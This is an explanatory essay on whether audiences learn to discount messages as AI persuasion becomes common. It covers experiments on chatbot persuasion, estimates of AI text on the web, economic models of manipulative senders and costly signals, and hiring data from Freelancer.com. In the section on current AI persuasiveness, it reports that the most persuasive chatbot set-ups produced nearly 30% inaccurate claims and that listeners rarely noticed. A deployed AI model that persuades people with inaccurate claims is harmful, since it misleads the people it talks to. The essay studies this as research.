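# Do audiences learn to discount messages as AI persuasion becomes common?

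## What does it mean to discount a message, and why might AI make people do it?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do, through text, images or conversation. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, in late 2022, producing a fluent and well-informed message has taken almost no money or effort. Academics, policymakers and technologists have worried that such systems could greatly influence public opinion. But people who know that anyone can easily produce a persuasive message may stop giving such messages much weight, which would limit AI's power to persuade them.

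Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, already discounts some of the many emails he receives from company founders. In May 2026, he wrote that a lot of them now come in "a hard-hitting journalistic style" (reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, 2026). In 2021, that style would have made a founder stand out, probably to their advantage. Graham now takes it as a sign that a chatbot wrote the email, and he stops reading. "It feels like being lied to," he wrote, and he thinks less of the sender.

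Graham's beliefs about who writes such prose and how much effort it takes them have changed, though for all he knows, the founders' sales are growing exactly as their email claims. Discounting here means giving a message less weight because of what one believes about its sender or channel. Vigilance is a wider term for the checks that people apply, knowingly or not, before they accept what they are told. Graham's ear for style is one such check. The East Hampton Star, a local newspaper in New York State, applied another when its editors ran a "suspiciously wordy" reader's letter through three commercial AI detectors, all of which rated it 100 percent AI. Most of the other letters they tested that week passed, so vigilance does not always lead to discounting.

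The habit has a slogan, "ai;dr", a play on "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). One reader used it in February 2026 to answer a long public letter from a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic. Leon Furze's blog post *AI;DR* (2026) traces how the phrase spread, helped by a developer who wrote, "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?" The complaint is about effort. A careful letter used to be evidence of a careful writer, because careless people found it hard to produce one.

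Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, put this reasoning into a formula. A reader who cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a message should form an impression of the sender that averages the two cases:

I_U = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

Here I_H is the impression the reader would form if she knew the sender wrote the message unaided, I_AI is the impression if she knew AI wrote it, and p_H and p_AI are the probabilities she gives to each case. Suppose she would rate the sender 80 out of 100 in the first case and 40 in the second. If she thinks a chatbot wrote a quarter of such letters, her rating is 70, and if she thinks it wrote half, her rating is 60. A sender who wrote the letter unaided loses the same 10 or 20 points as one who sent the same letter but used a chatbot.

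Real readers mostly fail to make this calculation. Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans emails from four invented situations, some personal and some professional. They told one group that the sender had written the email, a second that AI had, and a third that it could be either. The fourth group got no hint that AI might be involved. Readers who knew that AI had written the email judged the sender much more harshly. Readers with no hint rated the sender almost exactly as if the email were human work, in effect setting p_AI near zero. Even the readers who were told it could be either were too generous. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Two later experiments with more than 1,300 people, which Molnar described in an article for the University of Michigan, produced the same pattern.

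So people are very willing to discount messages they think AI wrote, but in ordinary correspondence they seldom consider that possibility. Graham may be unusual because he sees so many emails of one kind that he easily notices the pattern. He also says only that he has never *knowingly* finished an AI-written email, and any that he failed to recognise had their full effect on him.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

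People who become more suspicious may or may not become better judges. Two imaginary readers, Anna and Ben, each judge twenty headlines, ten true and ten false, and do equally well. After a year of hearing about AI fakes, they repeat the test with new headlines.

| | True headlines believed (of 10) | False headlines believed (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 20) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben at the start | 7 | 3 | 14 | 1.05 | 0 |
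| Anna after a year | 9 | 1 | 18 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Ben after a year | 4 | 1 | 13 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

An experimenter who showed Anna and Ben only false headlines would report the same improvement in both, since each now believes one fake instead of three. Their answers to true headlines would show that they changed in different ways. Anna has improved her discrimination, the ability to tell true messages from false ones (or honest senders from manipulative ones). Ben has shifted his response bias, a general tendency to believe or disbelieve messages, whether or not they are true. He now calls both true and false headlines "false" more often, and he makes one more mistake in total than before.

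The last two columns are the usual measures of the two abilities, from a branch of psychology called signal detection theory. Let H be the share of true headlines that a reader believes and F the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a positive c means a tendency to disbelieve. Ben's d′ has hardly changed, while his c has risen from zero to 0.77.

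Ben's lean toward rejecting headlines hurts him in this test because half the headlines are true, but it would help him in a channel that carries ninety false headlines for every ten true ones. There, his new habits would cut his errors from thirty to fifteen per hundred headlines, although he would reject six of the ten true headlines instead of three. Discounting a whole channel works the same way. It improves discrimination only if the clue that triggers it, such as a certain prose style, appears more often in bad messages than in good ones.

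### How persuasive AI is now

This would matter little if AI were weak at persuading people. Researchers measure persuasive strength as a persuasion effect, the average change in belief or behaviour that a message causes, compared with a group that did not get it. For example, if people who talked with a chatbot average 58 on a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, and comparable people who had no chat average 49, the effect is 9 points.

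The largest set of measurements comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Among the models used as their developers supplied them, the most persuasive was a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which moved people by 11.8 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many observers had feared most, added less than half a point. Telling models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect to 10.6 points from 8.3 when they were told only to be persuasive.

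Conversation also persuaded people more than static text did. In the version of the paper that *Science* accepted, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that reading a single 200-word message by one of two models had an effect of 6.1 or 6.9 points, depending on the model, and that conversation added about 3 points to each. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The team estimated that combining every technique they had tried would produce a maximum effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the outset. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate, but in the most persuasive set-ups nearly 30% were inaccurate.

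*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) addressed the open question of how AI's persuasiveness compares with a skilled human's, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations each. The experimenters paid bonuses of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues.

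| Persuader | Effect on political attitudes (points over control) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a canvasser.

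Speed explains much of the gap. The AI answered with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

People in these experiments were poor at catching falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Since listeners detected so little from the conversation itself, any protection would have to come from what they believed about the source. The experimenters did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the effects come from people who had little reason to discount what they heard. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI persuasion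 could limit itself if people come to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, but they call the evidence weak so far because labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

The numbers also call for caution because the participants were paid and gave a stranger a median of 14 minutes of attention, which few political messages get in ordinary life. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Lasting effects matter less, though, if a persuader can hold a new conversation every week.

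### How common AI content has become

People can only learn to discount AI messages if they meet enough of them, or hear that others do. In Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026), Joseph O'Leary reported that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking charity checks. Because staff choose which claims to check, that share doesn't directly measure what people see. For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, analysts reviewed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026 and judged that 46 had the potential for substantive consequences, while the other 66 had little or none.

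The estimate for web text is much firmer. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Detection software sometimes flags human writing as AI and sometimes misses AI writing, so they estimated its error rates, partly from pages that predate AI chatbots, and corrected for them. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

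In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a lower share, with signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. A likely reason for the difference is that they counted the pages one detector flagged and did not correct for those it missed. Language cannot explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third, but they could date only 10% to 15% of pages.

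Neither percentage measures what a typical reader sees. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected part of the web, which consists largely of small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most connected part, which includes sites such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Someone who mostly visits large, well-known sites therefore sees less AI text than the average suggests. Most of this text also need not be false or even persuasive, since the count would include a dog-walking service's price list that a chatbot had tidied up.

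AI can out-argue trained people in a text conversation, and its writing has spread to a large part of the web, but readers of ordinary personal messages hardly seem to suspect that AI might have written them. Economic theory gives reasons to expect that they will learn to, and people in markets such as job applications have had several years to do so. Do people adjust, and fast enough to matter? If so, do they adjust Anna's way or Ben's, and how much true information do they lose? Could an AI system working for the reader take over the checking, including the checks that people are too busy or too trusting to make?

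## Why would trust fall as persuasive messages multiply?

In his essay *Language models are persuasive* (2025), the psychologist Tom Stafford discusses experiments in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had chatbots argue with British adults, and a similar study of voters. He notes that the participants gave the chatbots the benefit of the doubt, and writes, "If that disappears, so does the persuasive power." He expects that "if models sacrifice accuracy to persuasion people will learn not to trust them". People have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, and he sees persuasive chatbots as a continuation of that history.

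In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the CNRS, France's national research centre, repeated an evolutionary argument that Richard Dawkins and a colleague made in the 1970s and 1980s. Animals keep attending to signals only if they gain from them on average, because a species that lost by listening would evolve to stop. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a human who points at something to help them. Modern people face a flood of information from sources they often cannot identify or argue with, and Mercier thinks "it makes sense to be kind of rationally sceptical" in that situation. But evolution takes many generations, and AI made fluent messages easy to produce within a few years, so his reasoning applies to AI only if individuals can also learn to stop listening.

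*Don't Panic (Yet)*, by the political communication researchers Simon and Altay (2025), argues mainly that mass persuasion has always been hard. It cites a campaign that showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and barely moved them. It also argues that distrust can stop repetition from making claims more believable. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, had warned that cheap output exposes people to a claim more often, and that familiarity alone can make a claim more believable. According to *Don't Panic (Yet)*, this effect "disappears if the source is not trusted", or if people think they are in a low-quality information environment. A flood of cheap messages might therefore make repetition less effective. In a companion article, *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay call current concerns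 "overblown in light of the available evidence". They were writing about the 2024 elections, before the largest measurements of chatbot persuasion appeared in *Science*.

Lower costs for bad actors can matter a great deal, because they can change how many manipulators there are for each honest sender. This weakens another reason for calm, which is that AI "merely gives bad actors a cost reduction, not new capabilities", as the essay *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* puts it.

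### A market with honest and manipulative senders

In a hypothetical market for food supplements, half the products lower blood pressure and half do nothing. Honest sellers say their product works if it does, and otherwise say nothing. Manipulators, a share m of all sellers, always say it works. They don't care whether the claim is true, which makes them what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitters. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) model bullshitters as senders who know no more than their audience does.

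Take 200 supplements and let half the sellers be manipulators. All the sellers of the 100 working products say that they work. Of the 100 useless products, honest sellers stay quiet about 50, and manipulators praise the other 50. A reader therefore hears 150 claims, of which 100 are true, and she should believe each one with 67% confidence. For any share of manipulators, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | claimed) = ½ ÷ (½ + ½m) = 1 ÷ (1 + m)

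| Share of manipulators (m) | Chance that a seller makes the claim | Belief after a claim | Belief after silence | Average belief | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 91% | 0% | 50% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 53% | 0% | 50% | 5% |

Silence always lowers the reader's belief to zero, because only honest sellers with useless products stay silent. Manipulators cannot shift the average belief of an audience that knows how many of them there are. The average stays at 50% because claims become less convincing in exact proportion as they become more common. With m at 0.5, for example, three-quarters of sellers make a claim, which raises the reader's belief to 67%, and the remaining quarter stay silent, which lowers it to zero.

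Manipulators can still stop the audience from learning. The last column shows how much of the reader's initial uncertainty (her expected squared error) the average seller removes. Where nine sellers in ten are manipulators, she is not fooled on average, but she learns almost nothing about which supplements work. Honest sellers suffer too, because their true claims raise her belief to only 53%.

Her belief declines gradually, but her behaviour may change suddenly. If she buys a supplement only when she is at least 80% sure that it works, she will act on claims as long as manipulators make up no more than a quarter of sellers. Beyond that point she buys from nobody, so even true claims have no effect on her purchases.

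An experimenter in this market would still find that claims persuade people. Compared with a control group that met no seller and stayed at 50%, people who heard the claim would be 41 points more confident when m is 0.1 and 17 points more when m is 0.5. A positive persuasion effect therefore doesn't prove that manipulators have fooled anyone, because it may reflect the honest senders who remain.

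Cheaper messages raise m, the share of sellers who are manipulators. Suppose the number of honest sellers is fixed, and a manipulator earns one penny per reader for each percentage point of belief above 50. When m is 0.1, a claim earns 41 pence per reader. If it also costs 41 pence to write and deliver, no more manipulators have a reason to join. If AI cuts the cost to 17 pence, manipulators keep joining until they make up half of all sellers. At about 3 pence, they keep joining until there are nine for every honest seller. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, a state in which senders and audiences each do the best they can given what the other side does. The first manipulators to use the cheaper tool make money, but later arrivals make readers more doubtful until that profit disappears. A filter that blocked some manipulators would lower the share that readers see.

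Trust falls only if readers notice that manipulation has become more common. Suppose m has risen to 0.5 and readers still assume it is 0.1. They give each claim a 91% chance of being true when they should give it 67%, and their average belief that a supplement works rises to 68%, although only half do. A manipulator still earns 41 pence per message at a cost of 17, so more keep joining as long as readers don't revise their estimate of m.

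Overreaction also causes errors. Readers who assume that m is 0.9 when it is 0.5 believe claims with 53% confidence, and their average belief falls to 39%. Like Ben in the headline test, they reject too many true claims.

### When everyone exaggerates by the same amount

Information can also survive a great deal of exaggeration. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) presents the best-known model of this, in which employers must infer employees' ability from their performance. Because pay depends on what employers expect an employee to produce, employees have a reason to work extra hard to look more able. Employers know this and allow for it. If they expect extra effort to add 10 points to everyone's output, they treat a score of 70 as a 60. An employee who would have scored 70 but skips the extra effort scores 60, which employers treat as a 50. Employees must therefore keep up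 the effort to get a fair assessment. Heinsalu's corrigendum (2018) fixed some errors in the mathematics without qualitatively changing the results.

Economists call this signal-jamming. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) applied it to managers who give up good long-term investments to raise this year's profits and so the share price. Investors cannot see how much the managers have given up, but they correctly guess the usual amount and subtract it. Stein writes that the market "is not fooled", yet managers still inflate their earnings. If investors took reported profits at face value, every manager would gain by inflating them, so honest reporting could not last. Stein compares the managers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best move leaves everyone worse off.

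In Stein's model, exaggeration grows with the weight investors put on current profits when they forecast future ones. Senders of persuasive messages might likewise exaggerate most where audiences rely most on those messages.

How much a sender exaggerates also depends on the penalty for lying. In an example from *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007), a sender wants the listener's estimate to exceed the truth by an amount b, and incurs a penalty of k × (size of the lie)² for misreporting. The exaggeration then rises toward a ceiling of b/k. If AI halved k by making it easier to fabricate support for a claim, the ceiling would double. Listeners who understood the sender's position would still work out the truth, because each true value leads to a different report.

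This works because listeners know how much to subtract from each message. Suppose AI help adds 10 points to the apparent quality of every letter. A reader can deduct 10 from each and judge them all accurately. Now suppose it adds 20 points to half the letters and nothing to the rest, and she cannot tell which are which. If all levels of true quality are about equally common, her best guess is still to deduct 10 from each. She is right on average, but she rates the unaided letters 10 points too low and the aided ones 10 points too high. The supplement market has the same problem, since readers cannot apply different deductions to manipulators and honest sellers.

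In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright explain that AI's effect on real messages depends on whether it improves experts' pitches more than other people's. If experts gain more, AI can widen the gap between the two groups and make it easier to choose between them. If weaker candidates gain more, the groups look more alike. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters in which lower-quality applicants' letters improved the most.

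### What cheap writing does to costly signals

Some messages are convincing because a sender without the right qualities would find them hard to produce. Economists call these costly signals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier gives the example of a gazelle that jumps on the spot in front of a pack of wild dogs. An injured or elderly gazelle cannot do this, so the dogs can take the jumping as evidence that they would lose a chase. He contrasts this with a foetus, which requests nutrients from its mother through hormones. The foetus cannot reliably show how much it needs, so both sides produce vast amounts of hormone, and the transfer of nutrients ends up about the same.

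In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used education to explain when people can trust a signal. Employers could trust a qualification, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people found it harder to obtain.

A cover letter can work the same way. Suppose a strong applicant needs one hour to add a unit of polish to a letter, and a weak applicant needs two. Either would spend up to six hours to get an interview. If employers interview only people whose letters have three units of polish, a weak applicant would need six hours and has nothing to gain by trying. A strong applicant spends three hours and gets the interview, so the letter separates the two groups.

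Now AI reduces the time for a unit of polish to 36 minutes for strong applicants and 48 minutes for weak ones. A weak applicant can produce three units in 2 hours 24 minutes, which is well worth the effort. If employers keep the old standard, everyone sends the same polished letter, and it no longer distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones. This is pooling, an outcome in which good and bad senders send the same message. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* is about a real case, the breakdown of honest signalling on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com.

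Employers could respond by raising the standard to 7.5 units. A weak applicant would again need six hours, so the letter would again separate the groups. But a strong applicant would now need four and a half hours instead of three, even though each unit takes less time than before, because AI has reduced the weak applicant's time per unit by a larger proportion. The time a strong applicant needs to stand out depends on the ratio between the two applicants' times per unit. As that ratio approaches one, a strong applicant must spend nearly as much time as the interview is worth. In practice, there is also a limit to how good a one-page letter can be, so employers may not be able to keep raising the standard.

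*How will Generative AI impact Communication?* (Gans, 2024) also considers the time it takes to read a message, which senders can reduce by writing more clearly. Suppose 35 of 100 emails are useful. A useful email is worth 10 minutes to the reader, and reading any email takes her 4 minutes, or 3 if the sender has laid it out well.

- If nobody takes the trouble to lay emails out well, reading all of them would give her 350 minutes of value for 400 minutes of work. She ignores them all.
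- If only the useful senders find it worth the trouble, she reads those 35 emails and comes out 245 minutes ahead.
- If AI makes good layout so cheap that everyone does it, she reads all 100 and comes out only 50 minutes ahead.

As emails become easier to write, she therefore benefits at first, when useful senders can get through, but then loses most of that gain as the other senders catch up. She is still better off than when she read nothing, though the whole gain could disappear if useful emails were rarer.

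Gans's second model leaves out this benefit of clarity. In it, senders can prove that a message matters only by putting visible effort into it. AI makes readers less likely to be able to tell how much effort a sender made, so fewer good messages get through. In his worked example, halving the chance that a given amount of effort shows cuts the share of good messages that readers accept by three quarters. Paul Graham's inbox seems close to this case, since a founder who wrote a punchy email by hand has no easy way to prove it.

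Companies that sell AI help also set its price and decide whom it suits, which affects how much employers can learn from application letters. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can pay a membership fee and a usage charge for AI without employers knowing. Weaker applicants save more work per unit of quality, so they start paying for AI at a lower standard of letter than stronger applicants do. Over some range of quality, improving a letter is less of a burden for a weaker applicant with AI than for a stronger one working by hand, so a slightly better letter doesn't show that its sender is stronger. A strong applicant would need a much better letter to stand out, and if the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit of being recognized, both groups send the same letter. Partial pooling is also possible, where only some of the weaker applicants send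 the same letter as the stronger ones and the rest reveal themselves by sending a basic one.

Easier imitation does not always have this effect. In Vaccari's model, employers can fully infer applicants' ability from their letters if at least two companies already have the same tool and sell it at cost with no membership fee, but strong applicants have to write better letters. In one of his examples, an improved tool raises the quality that strong applicants must reach by 17% and the total resources used to produce the evidence by about 3%, and employers learn no more than before. Applicants in that example still use fewer resources than they would without AI, but he shows that they can use more in other cases.

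Employers in the model can also ask for evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. A sufficiently demanding trial reveals ability by itself, so applicants buy no AI help. But a less demanding trial can backfire. Vaccari constructs a case in which letters fully reveal ability when there is no trial. If employers add a trial nine-tenths as demanding as full proof would require, the AI company makes more money by helping weaker applicants look like stronger ones, and employers learn less.

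These models deal with how readers judge ability, but readers of political messages must also judge honesty. A fluent letter was always weaker evidence of honesty than of skill, since a rich campaign could hire good writers to defend a false claim. When good writing becomes cheap, readers therefore lose less information about a large campaign's honesty than about a job applicant's skill. The change matters more for small-time manipulators, who could not afford a professional writer before.

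### What audiences would have to know

In the supplement market, readers protect themselves by knowing m, the share of sellers who are manipulators. They could learn it quickly if they checked claims. When one seller in ten is a manipulator, about 9% of claims are false, so a reader who learned the truth about 20 claims would expect to find about two false ones. When half are manipulators, 33% of claims are false, and she would expect to find about seven. If she learned the truth about only one claim in ten, she would need to hear 200 claims to get the same evidence.

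Zhu and Molnar's readers, who hardly suspected AI in everyday emails, did much worse than this. Learning that AI is in use can change how readers judge messages. When the recruiters in *Labor market signals* learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on high-quality letters that applicants had written themselves.

Readers must also know which messages to doubt. Suppose half of supplement sellers call and half email, and 10% of the callers and 90% of the emailers are manipulators. A reader who treats the two channels separately gives a caller's claim a 91% chance of being true and an emailer's claim 53%. A reader who knows only that half of all sellers are manipulators gives both claims 67%. This second reader trusts honest callers 24 points less because so many emailers are manipulators, and trusts manipulative emailers 14 points more.

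Labels could help readers recognise AI content, but they also give senders a reason to hide their use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform whose viewers mark down content with an AI label and punish creators whom the platform catches without one. Detection is imperfect, so some creators take the risk. In the model, the platform profits from requiring labels only while AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. As the technology improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict enforcement to partial screening, and then to no enforcement. If real platforms followed these incentives, viewers would lose the labels when AI content was hardest to recognise without them.

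People learn little even from a well-labelled channel if they never find out which claims were false. Someone who buys a useless supplement may see her blood pressure fall for other reasons and thank the seller. The problem is worse in politics. Mercier argues on evolutionary grounds that receivers have a reason to stop listening when listening harms them, but a false belief about trade policy does an individual voter almost no noticeable harm. Loyalty can slow the learning further, as people may forgive errors by a source that attacks the side they fear. Stafford makes his prediction for the "long-term" and does not estimate how fast trust would fall. The speed matters because manipulators benefit for as long as people trust messages more than they should.

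### What happens if some people stay credulous

People also differ in how much they adjust for exaggeration. Kartik and colleagues model a case in which a known share α of listeners believe every word and the rest understand the sender's motives. The sender exaggerates by b/α, where b is how far above the truth the sender wants listeners' average estimate to be. For example, a financial analyst who wants investors to value a £100 share at £110 on average would overstate its value by £10/α.

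| Share of credulous investors | Analyst's report | Credulous investors' estimate | Careful investors' estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £120 | £120 | £100 | £110 |
| 10% | £200 | £200 | £100 | £110 |

Careful investors work backward from the report to the truth, however many other investors are careful. But as more people become careful, the analyst deceives the remaining credulous investors more severely and still gets the average he wants. An experimenter who measured only the average would miss this worsening deception. When a sender faces a single listener, exaggeration can benefit the sender even if the listener isn't credulous, as long as the sender believes the listener might be.

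This result holds only if the analyst can report any figure, however high. If there is a maximum, the analyst gives the same report for a range of high estimates, so careful investors lose information too. The supplement market is an extreme case, because a seller can only make the claim or say nothing.

Suppose a fifth of readers there are still 91% confident in every claim they read. Even if manipulators outnumbered honest sellers so heavily that everyone else stayed at about 50%, a claim would still raise average confidence to 58% and earn about 8 pence per reader. Once a message costs less than that, manipulators keep joining whatever the careful readers do. The careful readers avoid being fooled, but they can learn almost nothing from the messages about which supplements work.

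## Have audiences already discounted messages that AI made cheap?

Employers who hire freelancers online are the best-measured case. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for short jobs, such as building a website, with a price and a brief written proposal. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin explains that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes and struggle to tell good workers from bad ones. Because nearly all the applicants are strangers, a proposal that shows some care can make a real difference to who gets hired.

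Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs on the site, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications workers sent for them between January 2021 and July 2024. The site stores the text of each proposal, the employer's choice, any rating for the finished job and, usually, how long the worker spent on the application. Galdin and Silbert could therefore check whether employers stopped rewarding careful proposals and whether they were right to stop.

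### What a tailored proposal was worth

They had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, read proposals beside their job posts and give 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five criteria concern tailoring, for example whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. The other four concern general quality, such as clear English and evidence of relevant experience. With C for the tailoring points (at most 10) and G for the general ones (at most 8), the score is

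score = 18/28 × (2C + G)

The score runs from 0 to 18 and counts tailoring double. To catch workers who reuse a letter, Galdin and Silbert set C to zero if the proposal differs from another by the same worker in fewer than 4% of its words. A proposal with 5 points for tailoring and all 8 for general quality scores 11.6, or 5.1 if the worker pasted it from another application. In a small check, the model's marks were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' marks were to each other.

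They then estimated how much more employers would pay for an applicant with a higher score, comparing applicants for the same job and controlling for their reputation, country and speed.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as one extra point | about $9 | about $3 |
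| Price cut that helps as much as one extra standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star finish per extra point, among workers hired | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on a proposal helped a worker as much as asking for $26 less. By 2024 it helped only as much as asking for $15 less, even though a standard deviation now covered more points. Each point had lost almost two thirds of its value. The wider spread rules out the simplest explanation, that all proposals had come to look alike. Employers could still see differences between proposals but cared less about them.

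Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, applications that scored three points higher were 30% to 40% more likely to win the job, among those the employer probably looked at. This advantage began to shrink after the release and fell to about 10% after April 2023, when Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click.

A tailored proposal used to be a sign of effort, though the effort was small. Workers spent an average of a minute and a half reading a post and writing a proposal. When the same worker spent longer, the proposal usually scored higher, and workers who spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with five stars. Proposals made with the writing tool averaged 11.9 points, more than twice the old average, but the ones that took longer scored lower, so a high score was no longer a sign of effort.

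Employers were therefore right to care less about tailoring, and perhaps should have cared even less. In 2024 they still favoured tailored proposals by an amount worth $15, although a higher score no longer predicted a good result. The evidence on results is weaker than the evidence on hiring, because only hired workers receive a rating, and the 2024 figure rests on 1,659 of them. Employers who hired someone with a poor proposal may also have seen another good sign in that worker, which would make tailoring look less useful than it was.

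Galdin and Silbert modeled the site as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals from the model to estimate what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. In this simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these shifts in the real market, where proposals had lost much but not all of their influence by 2024. Galdin and Silbert also inferred ability from workers' bids and effort, since no one measured it directly.

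Price explains part of the simulated shift. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers have little to compare except bids. Average wages fall by 5%, and employers are about as well off as before because cheaper labour makes up for their worse hiring choices. Most of the harm falls on good workers who can no longer show their ability.

### What employers used instead

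In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs on Freelancer.com from January to September 2023, the months around the launch of the writing tool. They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between a letter and the job post, a cruder method than Galdin and Silbert's. Their main outcome was the callback, in which an employer opens a private chat with an applicant. Only workers with certain paid memberships had the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. After the launch, the tool produced about 17% of letters, and workers sent more than three quarters of those within a minute of clicking on it.

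After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and its link to job offers disappeared. The change appeared in the first month and lasted to the end of the data. Cui and colleagues found that letters at every level of tailoring had lost some of their advantage, so AI had not merely pushed most letters past the point where more tailoring helps.

Employers also discounted letters that workers wrote without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for these letters, compared with 70% for letters from the tool. Zhu and Molnar's averaging formula predicts this kind of loss for unaided writers. But some of the workers who avoided the site's tool probably used ChatGPT elsewhere, so the 36% may overstate the discount on letters written without AI.

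The bigger drop for letters from the tool suggests that employers could partly recognise them, or could recognise those written with less effort. Among these letters, about three extra minutes of editing was associated with a chance of winning the job that was 0.29 percentage points higher, when the average chance was 0.44%. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the success. It is also unclear whether access to the tool helped workers. Cui and colleagues estimate that it raised callbacks by about 5%, but call this result suggestive because it depends heavily on their assumptions.

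Employers who had hired someone in the three months before the launch adjusted more than others. The link weakened by 51% for them and by 29% for the rest. Learning from bad hires cannot explain much of this, since few employers on the site hire repeatedly. Cui and colleagues suggest that even inexperienced employers may have heard about AI in the news or noticed an unusual number of polished letters among their applications.

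Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project did not change, and neither did wages. Cui and colleagues think work histories partly made up for the information employers had lost.

However, stable totals are weak evidence that employers still chose well. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the overall hiring rate falls by only 1.5%, but employers' choice of workers becomes much worse. They also estimate that what employers can see about a worker apart from the proposal, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. In their sample from after ChatGPT's release, 84% of applicants had not yet won a job on the site, so they had no reputation to show.

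Over a longer period, reputation may lose value too. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 workers on Upwork, a similar site, from 2021 to March 2026. It estimated how much each part of a worker's profile contributed to their expected number of contracts. In the work most exposed to AI, such as translation, the combined contribution of self-descriptions, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work, with reputation falling about as much as self-description. The contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Some of the fall is built into the method, because the parts must add up to an overall drop of about 7% in contracts for exposed work, but the rise in the contribution of price is not.

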